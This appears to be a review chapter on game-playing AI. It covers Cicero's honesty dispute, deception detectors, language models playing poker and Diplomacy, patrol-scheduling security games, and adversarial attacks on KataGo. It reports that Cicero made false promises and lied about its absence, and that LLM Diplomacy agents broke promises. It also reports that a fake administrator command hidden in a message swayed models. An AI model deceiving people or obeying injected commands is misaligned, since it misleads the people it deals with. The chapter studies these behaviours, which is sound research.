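The figures for broken commitments are rougher. Experts checked the detector on 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of the 28, a recall of 0.71, but only 20 of the 39 messages it flagged were real cases, a precision of 0.51. Many of the false alarms occurred because the program misread the English. In one, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia if it lost the province, and the program treated this as a promise to move there. The persuasion detector did better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

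The players suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from Cicero and 7.1 per cent of those from other humans. These suspicions are weak evidence of who was lying, because people are very bad at spotting lies. Senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies.

Humans lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to humans as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 per cent. This exaggerates the difference, because humans wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Lies made up about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of their messages to humans. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more freely because they believed it would not hold a grudge. That belief was largely right,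 since Cicero's planning does not model relationships beyond the current turn.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a question session on Reddit in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed with a player, because its plans might change, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

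Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined records of Cicero's games and concluded that these claims were false. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because the promise to England came after the agreement with Germany. They also found that Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

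Their third example is unrelated to strategy. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Much of this follows from the design. The broken agreement with England is to be expected from a program that recomputes its plan after every message and will abandon a likely move for a gain of one or two percentage points. The remark about the girlfriend probably imitates the training games, in which people chatted about their lives. The language model had no information about the technical fault. Brown and colleagues knew that it tended to invent personal details, and they blocked about a hundred words and phrases to reduce this.

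The promise to England is harder to excuse. Cicero's messages are based on its real plans only for the current turn. Its statements about later turns come from a network that imitates people, and a promise to help *if* someone invades may well be one of these. The filter for messages that contradict the plan also missed about a third of them in the team's own test. Either gap could have let the promise through, and England would then have been deceived even though no part of the program had calculated that a false promise would help.

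The two sides also mean different things by honesty. For Cicero's makers, a message is honest if it matches what the program plans to do at the time. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it regularly creates false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome other than accuracy. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, and it covers bluffs. Their examples include Cicero's promises, Pluribus's poker bluffs and the feints of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Cicero's third filter is hard to classify under this definition, because it never writes a false sentence but chooses what to leave out according to how the recipient would react.

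Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, also set aside researchers' intentions. They propose four risk levels for research on deceptive systems, based on how much harm the research could do. On this scale, Meta's effort to make Cicero honest would not lower the project's risk level.

Park and colleagues' examples refute "never" but not "largely", because a few exchanges don't show how common deception was among more than 5,000 messages. In the 2024 re-test, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments a game and each human about 1.4. Per message, Cicero broke commitments to humans about half as often as humans did. That lower rate seems to favour Cicero's makers, but it mostly reflects how much Cicero wrote. It sent about 205 messages per seat, many of them containing no promise, compared with 107 for each human.

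The re-test can't settle the matter for two further reasons. Its detector compares promised moves with actual moves, so it misses a player who pretends to be an ally, which is close to what Park and colleagues describe. It also counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment, so some of Cicero's 53 cases with humans may be changes of plan of the kind its makers openly admitted. But the data contradict the harsher verdict May gave USC Viterbi, that Cicero's messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If that were generally true, the detector should have found far more broken commitments. The fairest description is that Cicero usually did what it had said it would do on the current turn and gave almost no weight to older promises.

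### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

Cicero's ability to judge positions can also help a person decide whether to believe a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in CTRL-D (CounTerfactual RL against Deception), a deception detector that compares what would happen if the receiver did or didn't follow the proposal, and if the proposer did or didn't keep the promise.

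A proposal consists of what the proposer wants the receiver to do and what the proposer promises in return. CTRL-D first translates the message into moves, as the 2024 detector did. It then uses Cicero's value function to estimate each player's expected score in different cases. In the border example, Austria asks Italy to withdraw its army and promises to do the same. Suppose the estimates, in percentage points of the final score, are as follows.

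| Italy | Austria | Italy's expected score | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws | Keeps the promise | 18 | 16 |
| Withdraws | Attacks | 9 | 20 |
| Follows its own plan | Keeps the promise | 15 | 14 |
| Follows its own plan | Attacks | 12 | 13 |

CTRL-D calculates three numbers from such estimates:

- The *bait* is what the receiver would gain by following the proposal if the promise were sincere. Here it is 18 − 15 = 3 points.
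- The *switch* is what the receiver would lose if the proposer broke the promise after the receiver had followed the proposal, or 18 − 9 = 9 points.
- The *edge* is what a proposer who means to break the promise gains if the receiver believes it, or 20 − 13 = 7 points.

A swindler's offer would have a tempting bait, a damaging switch and a large edge. If Austria gained nothing from Italy's withdrawal, it would have little reason to lie. CTRL-D feeds these three numbers, along with a numerical representation of the message's wording, into a small neural network that learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate a lie.

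The examples came from games collected by Peskov and colleagues, in which senders had marked their own lies. The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 other messages from these games, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave the same task to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. In one approach, the model was given the board, the message and the orders that Cicero expected the sender to give, and directly classified the message as deceptive or not. In the other, it counted how many of the promised orders differed from the expected ones, and the message was classified as a lie if at least half did.

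| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Language model, comparison of orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D, with humans translating the messages into moves | 0.960 | 0.300 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, but it missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these cases, the program could not extract any proposed moves, often because the lie concerned loyalty, an excuse or something the sender was hiding. The language model's direct judgment flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages. Its precision was 0.095, hardly better than the 0.08 expected from picking messages at random, since 8 per cent of the messages were lies.

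The second test used messages from games Meta had collected, including some with Cicero. The messages had no labels for lies, so human reviewers checked the flagged ones against the orders the senders later gave. CTRL-D flagged 1.4 per cent of the messages with a precision of 0.727. The language model flagged 6.6 per cent with a precision of 0.282 when it compared orders. Direct judgment flagged 41.3 per cent, too many to check.

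In every 1,000 messages, CTRL-D would thus raise about 14 alarms, 10 of them justified, while the comparison of orders would raise 66, 19 of them justified. On these games, the language model found more of the lies but raised far more false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Wongkamjan and colleagues want to make players stop and reconsider before they accept a suspicious offer, and players will soon ignore a warning that is usually wrong. The test also included only one small language model, so it doesn't show how a much stronger one would do.

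The researchers have not yet tested whether such warnings help people during a game. They also point out that knowledge of how to detect deception could help future systems hide it.

CTRL-D can estimate how tempting it would be for a player to break a promise, but some players resist the temptation. This led to its only false alarm in the first test. Germany told Russia that Austria had asked for help against Russia, suggested a move, and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. The offer looked suspicious because Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its word.

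## Language models playing poker and Diplomacy without a solver

In Cicero, a language model wrote the messages and a separate planner chose the moves. An organisation that buys an AI adviser today usually gets a general language model that does both jobs. Such a model learned mainly from text, and there is no proven limit on how much an opponent could win against it. In poker, researchers can measure how much such a model loses by playing it against programs that play close to equilibrium.

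### Losing to a solver

In the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program. GTO stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program learned through self-play and computes its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it won by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand against Slumbot, the strong program that Fan and Farina later used as their test opponent.

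Each model played 5,000 hands without a calculator or any other tool. It received its cards, the betting so far and the legal actions as text, and replied with an action and a short explanation.

Luck can easily hide the better player over 5,000 hands. GPT-5.4 finished its match 290 mbb/hand ahead of the solver. The benchmark corrects for luck with a method called AIVAT, which uses the solver's known strategy:

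1. It replaces the solver's actual cards with an average over all the hands the solver could have held. This cuts GPT-5.4's winnings to 55 mbb/hand.
2. It subtracts 96 for the favourable cards that GPT-5.4 received and that came up on the table.
3. It subtracts 138 for the solver's random choices, which happened to suit GPT-5.4.

The result is a loss of about 178 mbb/hand. The correction favours neither side on average, and it gives the same precision as ten times as many uncorrected hands. These are some of the results from March 2026, with margins of one standard error:

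| Player | Loss to the solver (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | 178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 223 ± 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 ± 23 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 575 ± 69 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | 600 ± 77 |
| Folding every hand | 646 ± 17 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 ± 131 |

The top four are too close to rank. Strong professionals win about 50 mbb/hand, and even the best model lost at three times that rate. But GPT-4 had lost more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 less than three years later. GPT-5.3 lost no more to the solver than Slumbot, a specialised champion program from 2018. Much of the gain comes from the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. Without it, GPT-5.4 did little better than folding every hand.

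Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, which makes a hand look stronger than it is. GPT-4 once concluded that there were five fives on the table when there were three fives, a six and a two. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, but wrote that it held king-queen and had "complete air with no pair". Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only part of the gap between the models and the solver.

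### Mistakes that a solver does not punish

A match against a solver also doesn't reveal when a player chooses the right actions in the wrong proportions. Provost and colleagues distinguish this mistake, which loses money only when an opponent exploits it, from choosing an action that an equilibrium player would never choose, which loses money against the solver.

In the earlier bluffing example, a bettor who never bluffs still makes the full $75 a hand against an opponent who calls half the time. The bettor makes less only if the opponent notices and folds to every bet. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it would never exploit a player's failure to bluff.

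Language models have habits that an opponent could exploit. When the solver opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could tell when it was strong. The models also tended to play the same hand the same way every time. Provost and colleagues consider them "likely highly exploitable". The losses in the table are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much a well-informed opponent could win.

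Language models can describe equilibrium play without choosing each action as often as the equilibrium requires. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls for models that can put a solver's choices into words. Its method uses solver data and reduced the distance between the models' action frequencies and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. On this scale, if a solver calls 60 per cent of the time and folds the rest, a player who calls 50 per cent of the time and folds the rest is 0.2 away.

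### Written rules and the choice between them

Li, Wang and Huang tested whether better guidance could make up for some of these weaknesses. Their program, PokerSkill, uses ordinary code to assign the hand to one of 23 classes and the betting to one of about 60 patterns. The code then looks up advice for that situation in a library written by experienced players on the team. Each class of hand has an allowance for betting and calling, and large bets use up more of it. The best pair on the table, for example, can typically bet in two rounds and call in all three. The code offers the model only the actions that fit the allowance, and the model picks one.

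The team ran its tests in April and May 2026 against the same solver, again with margins of one standard error:

| Player | Loss without the rules (mbb/hand) | Loss with the rules (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| No language model | – | 132 ± 19 |

In the last row, the code took the first action on its list. The rules and GPT-5.5 lost equally heavily on their own, but less than half as much together. The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more than twice their standard errors. For Claude Opus 4.7, the margin of error is too wide to rule out chance.

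Li and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call the decision-binding problem. A model explains pot odds or bluffing well when asked, but during a hand several principles apply at once and point to different actions. The community cards may suggest caution while the pot odds favor a call, and the model often follows the wrong principle. On this account, the written rules work because they settle which principle applies.

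The results fit both this explanation and a simpler one, in which the code helps mainly by reading the cards correctly and removing the worst options. The rules also aren't independent of solvers, since they include tables of how often to play each starting hand, based on the experts' knowledge of equilibrium play.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) give more direct evidence of a gap between what language models know and how they act. They tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five games simple enough for a solver to compute the right play at every decision. They asked each model for its move in one request and for the probabilities it gave to the opponent's hidden cards or pieces in another. The moves were best replies to the stated probabilities 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random moves. In 10 of 38 combinations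 of model, game and opponent, the model always made the same move, although the solver's moves varied with the situation. The two requests described the opponent differently, so the mismatch may partly reflect the wording. Much larger models may also be more consistent.

The newest scores against the solver are for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They do not cover the GPT-6 family, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and may already be out of date. In November 2026, Chen reported in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that models which could barely beat this single-player card game months earlier now won more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. That game has no opponent who looks for weaknesses, so this progress may not mean that models have become harder to exploit.

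### Letting the model call a solver

A language model can also leave the calculation to a program that does it well. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first examined how models play without that help. GPT-4o described a king and a ten as weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. A 3-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

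The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to request an action and the odds from a solver before deciding. The model first learned from examples of such requests, then practiced with rewards for matching the solver's action. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with one private card each, the untrained model lost 68.5 chips over 100 hands to a strategy computed with CFR+, while the trained model lost 3. In limit hold'em, its loss to a neural-network version of the same method fell from 101 chips to 5. A hundred hands are enough to show an improvement this large, but too few to show how close the model came to the solver.

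Training the model to play without the solver helped less. The same model, trained to imitate solver-approved play and then rewarded according to the solver's regrets, still lost 34 chips in Leduc hold'em. Its explanations sounded more professional, but its errors about hand strength largely remained.

This approach needs a solver for the game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, reversed the roles and used a language model to prepare a game for a solver by helping to decide which hands the solver can treat as the same. The model reads the rules, proposes features such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, and scores every hand on them. Ordinary code then groups the hands by their scores, and the solver computes the strategy.

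On two poker positions published with Libratus, the resulting strategies were up to 62 per cent less exploitable than strategies that grouped hands by their average chance of winning. The method also beat a simple ranking of hands in a betting game the researchers had invented, so the model could not have read about it. The poker gains required a leading model. In this method the quality of the play comes from the solver, not the language model, and the researchers could measure exploitability exactly.

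### Leagues of language models

Most comparisons of language models at poker have them play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which is on Kaggle, Google's data science platform. Ten models available in February 2026 played 900,000 hands, 20,000 for each pair. To reduce the effect of luck, every sequence of cards was dealt twice with the seats swapped. Within each set of 100 hands, the models could read the full history, including the opponent's cards from earlier hands, and adapt.

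GPT-5.2 won 466 mbb/hand on average, o3 won 297, Grok 4 won 271 and Claude Opus 4.5 won 176. GPT-5 mini lost 949, about two-thirds of the losing models' combined losses. Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but it won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by wide margins. Against the solver in March 2026, however, Grok 4 lost nearly three times as much as Claude Opus 4.5. The settings differed, since the solver's matches used deeper stacks and treated every hand separately, but a model's league result also depends on how much it wins from the weakest players.

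For the same reason, a league can't measure how exploitable its winner is. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock would top a league whose other members prefer scissors, but any newcomer who noticed could win every round by playing paper. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which seats 17 models at tables of ten, has the same limitation. GPT-5.2 came first there too, only slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

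*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scored nine skills separately to learn more from such a league. Seven models played 1,000 hands in 50 short tournaments. Grok 4 had the highest scores for bluffing and for reading opponents, GPT-5.4 for staying steady after bad luck, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for getting the facts of a hand right. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips, 15,730, but ranked fifth on the average of the nine scores. Either the scores miss something that wins chips or a plain average weights them badly, and seven models are too few to show which.

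The same study tested memory by letting models keep notes on their opponents from one tournament to the next. With notes, GPT-5.4 did about 115 chips per tournament better than without them, while Kimi K2 did 109 worse and Claude Opus 4.6 did 43 worse. Each comparison used ten pairs of tournaments, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Kaggle's league also includes Werewolf, an eight-player game of discussion and deception. Two players are secretly werewolves, who "kill" a player each night, and each day everyone discusses and votes on whom to eliminate. One villager, the Seer, can learn other players' identities but has to share what they know without becoming a target. Over about 31,000 games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best as both werewolves and villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast reduced their team's chances of winning when they played the Seer.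 Gemini 3 Pro had lost 152 mbb/hand in the poker league, so a model's rank in one game of hidden information is a poor predictor of its rank in another.

### Diplomacy with any model

Cicero had to learn Diplomacy from human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The software describes the board in text, listing each unit's neighbouring territories, nearest enemies and legal moves. The models then exchange private or public messages and give their orders. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power from enemy to ally.

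In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The games stopped in the game year 1925. The score adds the years survived since 1900 to the final number of supply centres, with a bonus for an early win, so a model that survives to 1925 with 14 centres gets 39. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2, Kimi K2 40.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5 and the much smaller Mistral-Small 31.1. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid.

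The wording of the instructions greatly affected play. At first, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay in place 59 per cent of the time. After the researchers told it, among other things, that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", the rate fell to 24 per cent. With the same new instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three.

Negotiation did not clearly help o3, the strongest model. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, a gap that chance would produce about once in 50 tries. With messages, the gap shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be luck. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

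GPT-4o also identified promises in eight games for each of four models and checked whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. The models were best at keeping promises to stay out of a fight, but all four broke most of their promises to support another power's units or to join an attack. This is much worse than Cicero's record in the 2024 re-test, although that study counted broken commitments per message, not per promise. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes rather than betrayals, because models without special training often get support orders wrong.

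Another experiment tested how easily messages could change a model's loyalties. Turkey, hated by the other six powers, all played by copies of Mistral-Small, had one round of messages to improve its standing. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator command hidden in a message shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. An AI adviser that reads an adversary's messages could be manipulated the same way, though larger models may resist better than Mistral-Small.

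Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how people and models negotiate. They used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including proposing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. For each tactic, players who used it more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing concrete moves, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres.

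In the same situations, language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and training them on human messages reduced the difference. The study does not establish that the human mix causes success, because a player whose alliance is going well has more moves to discuss and more reason to be friendly. The tactics may partly be a result of doing well.

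## Rules, payoffs and simulators: what the methods need from a real conflict

Libratus, Ataraxos and Cicero each had a complete list of legal moves, an exact scoring rule and a simulator that could run the game as often as their developers liked. A general or a foreign minister has little of this, and each missing piece weakens the guarantees that made the programs trustworthy.

### What a war leaves out

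A poker player can only fold, call or raise. In a war, the enemy can cut an undersea cable, bribe an official or persuade a neutral country to close its airspace, and planners may not have thought of any of these. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to limit an opponent's gains only when the opponent uses moves in the model. The poker programs that had solved only a simplified game lost heavily in the full one for a similar reason.

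Chips measure exactly what each poker player has won, but a government has to estimate what a port, an alliance or a month's delay is worth, both to itself and to the enemy. The two sides usually share some interests, such as avoiding a nuclear exchange. When they do, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result, because an enemy's mistake or change of plan can hurt both sides.

Ataraxos learned in a simulator that processes millions of moves a second and holds the true rank of every hidden piece. A war simulator has to approximate supply, morale and politics, and often nobody can check a guess about the enemy's hidden forces until the war is over. A program trained in such a simulator can at best find an equilibrium of the simulated war.

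The promise not to lose holds only on average over many games, but a country may fight a particular enemy once in a generation. If a program recommends attacking with a probability of 30 per cent and the commander attacks and fails, the failure doesn't show that 30 per cent was wrong. Repetition also allowed researchers to measure how good the programs were. Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker, and nobody can collect a record like that for an adviser on wars.

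### A game with one wrong number

A small example shows what a mistaken payoff does. A defender has one air-defence battery and two sites to protect, a port and a fuel depot. The attacker can strike one of them. The strike fails if the battery is there and destroys the site if it isn't. The defender's planners estimate that losing the port would cost 6 points and losing the depot 3, and they assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender's results are then:

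| | Attacker strikes the port | Attacker strikes the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at the port | 0 | −3 |
| Battery at the depot | −6 | 0 |

If the battery is at the port with probability p, the defender loses an average of 6(1 − p) points from a strike on the port and 3p points from a strike on the depot. Both losses are 2 points when p = 2/3. A solver therefore recommends placing the battery at the port two times in three, and it calculates an expected loss of at most 2 points, whatever the attacker does.

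Now suppose that the depot holds the only fuel the defender's fighters can use, so its true value is 12 points. The correct equation is then 6(1 − p) = 12p, which gives p = 1/3, the reverse of the recommended mix, and an expected loss of 4. A defender who follows the original advice leaves the depot unprotected two times in three. An attacker who knows about the fuel will strike the depot and cause an average loss of 8 points, four times what the solver calculated.

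The solver's output doesn't show this. Whether the planners enter 3 or 12, the solver finds an exact equilibrium and reports an exploitability of zero, because it measures exploitability in the game they entered. In the real game, the first strategy has an exploitability of 4 points.

Misjudging what the attacker wants does no harm here if the planners have valued their own sites correctly, because the two-thirds mix limits the loss to 2 points at either site. The damage came from misjudging the defender's own losses. Planners who are unsure about the depot can run the solver with several values, though they will only do this for numbers they think to doubt. If they cautiously prepare for a depot value of 12 and the true value is 3, they lose at most 4 points instead of 2.

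### Where the assumptions nearly hold: patrols and checkpoints

The police at Los Angeles International Airport face a similar problem every day. They have too few officers and dogs to cover every road and terminal, and anyone planning an attack can watch where they patrol. In August 2007 they began scheduling road checkpoints and dog patrols with a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes). In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) believe this was the first use of game theory to recommend day-to-day security operations.

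ARMOR treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying. The police commit to a random mix of schedules. The attacker learns the probabilities by watching, then strikes where the expected gain is largest. For each target, the program needs only four numbers, the payoffs to the police and to the attacker when the target is covered and when it isn't. Airport safety experts supplied these numbers, based ultimately on how many people an attack might kill. The program also allows for several types of attacker with different aims.

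*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on whether ARMOR worked. Previously, the police had set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it in a fixed, repeating sequence, so an observer could predict the next location. Within the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams on a schedule that treated all terminals alike. In laboratory games, volunteers playing the attacker also did worse against ARMOR's schedules. In January 2009, police found firearms at seven checkpoint stops, which led to five arrests.

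The arrests are weak evidence for ARMOR, because a larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. Nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred. The better evidence is that ARMOR replaced a predictable routine. The police could also override its schedules, but they chose not to and used it for ten more years.

The US Coast Guard has used a related program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. Shieh, An and colleagues built it with the Coast Guard and describe the work in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (2012). They grouped the targets into nine patrol areas, partly because boat crews felt that a list of individual targets micromanaged them. The program generates every route that starts and ends at the base within the time limit, with a shorter or longer inspection in each area. Risk analysts valued the targets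 by economic damage and loss of life.

PROTECT assumes an imperfectly calculating attacker, who chooses each target with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected gain), where λ measures how carefully the attacker calculates. With λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and with a very large λ the attacker almost always picks the best target. After discussions with Coast Guard experts, the team used λ = 1.5. At that value, an attacker choosing between two targets picks the one with an expected gain one point higher about 82 per cent of the time.

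Before PROTECT, the patrols followed a weekly pattern, with few on one day and many on another. Afterwards the pattern disappeared and crews patrolled the valuable areas steadily. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent. Crews also reported more illicit activity with the same number of boats, though at the same time they had received better guidance on how to patrol.

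Researchers could run a controlled test on the Los Angeles rail system because fare evasion is so common there that they can count results. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared the new schedules with the usual patrols over 21 days in 2013. Officers using the new schedules caught significantly more evaders. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls the rail trials the largest field evaluation of security games and describes the evaluation of the earlier systems as potentially "quite limited". Milind Tambe, whose group built all these systems, also co-wrote most of the studies that assess them.

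Patrols suit the method because a computer can list the defender's possible moves, and because the same problem returns every day, so randomising is useful and mistakes come to light. The method assumes that the attacker knows the schedule's probabilities, so the defender doesn't need to guess what the attacker believes. The payoffs are also unusually simple. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues point out in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that the loss from an attack on Terminal 1 is the same whether the police were guarding Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. In a war, losing one position usually changes the value of the others.

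Even so, the payoffs remain estimates. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to them can change the best schedule arbitrarily. In their own test, multiplying all the police's losses by four barely changed the schedules, but this is weak evidence that errors in the payoffs are harmless. In the example of the port and the depot, the same change would leave the two-thirds mix as it was, while raising only the depot's value reverses it. Shieh and colleagues tested random errors in the attacker's payoffs and found that the defender did slightly better with them. They had planned for an attacker whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, so any other aim helped the defender. Neither test covers a defender who has misjudged the value of one target compared with another.

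A theorem from 2026 adds a further weakness when the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites. Shieh and colleagues give an example with two targets:

| | Defender if covered | Defender if not | Attacker if covered | Attacker if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| Target 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

With one patrol, the standard solution covers target 1 with probability 5/11 and target 2 otherwise. The attacker then expects the same gain from either target, but the defender averages 2.3 points if the attack is on target 2 and only 0.6 if it is on target 1. The standard solution is fragile because it assumes that the attacker picks target 2. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all such games, if the defender's best plan is randomised, the attacker has another reply that is equally good for the attacker but worse for the defender.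 This does not happen in games where the two sides' payoffs are exactly opposed.

If the defender covers target 1 slightly more often, say 47 per cent of the time, target 2 becomes the attacker's better choice and the defender still gets 2.0 points. But an attacker who chooses target 1 anyway, through error or spite, loses less than 0.2 points and cuts the defender's result to about 0.8. For ARMOR, Taylor and colleagues tried three assumptions about how attackers choose between equally good targets and found little difference, so the weakness may often be mild in practice.

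### Exact rules are not enough: attacks on Go programs

Go has exact rules and an undisputed score, and programs play it far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained an opponent, called an adversary, entirely in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

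The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games without computer help.

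KataGo's developers then added positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for an attack on a copy of KataGo and the copy learned to defend against it. The second was a newly trained program that used a different type of neural network, a transformer. The table shows how often adversaries won. The amount of search is roughly the number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

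| Defending program | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with still more training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
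| The same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, against another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against known attacks, and KataGo's retrained versions never lost to the original adversary. But each time, the researchers could train a new adversary that won often, and most of the reliable attacks still used rings. The defences made attacks take more computation, and more search usually helped.

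Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never meet positions that good players avoid creating. An enemy who obtained a copy of a military adviser could look for such gaps in the same way, and the adviser's confidence in its advice would not reveal them. Wang and colleagues suggest that counterfactual regret minimisation or the regularised self-play used in Stratego may resist such attacks better. DeepStack withstood a simpler search for weaknesses in poker. Nobody has yet reported an equally determined attack on Ataraxos or Obscuro.

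### Learning the rules instead of receiving them

A program can also learn how a game works from experience. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned models of perfect-information games through play and used them to look ahead. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) extends this approach to games with hidden information, using a program called LAMIR.

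LAMIR learns from complete records of games to predict which moves are legal, what follows from each pair of moves and when the game ends. It also learns to group similar situations, so the search handles only a limited number of groups. During a game it looks ahead in this learned model and does not need to be given the rules. The tests used Goofspiel, a card game in which two players bid for prizes, in versions that hid the bids. Some decisions involved more than 10¹⁸ possible positions. LAMIR won between 54 and 80 per cent of games against a program that used DeepNash's training method and, like DeepNash, did not search.

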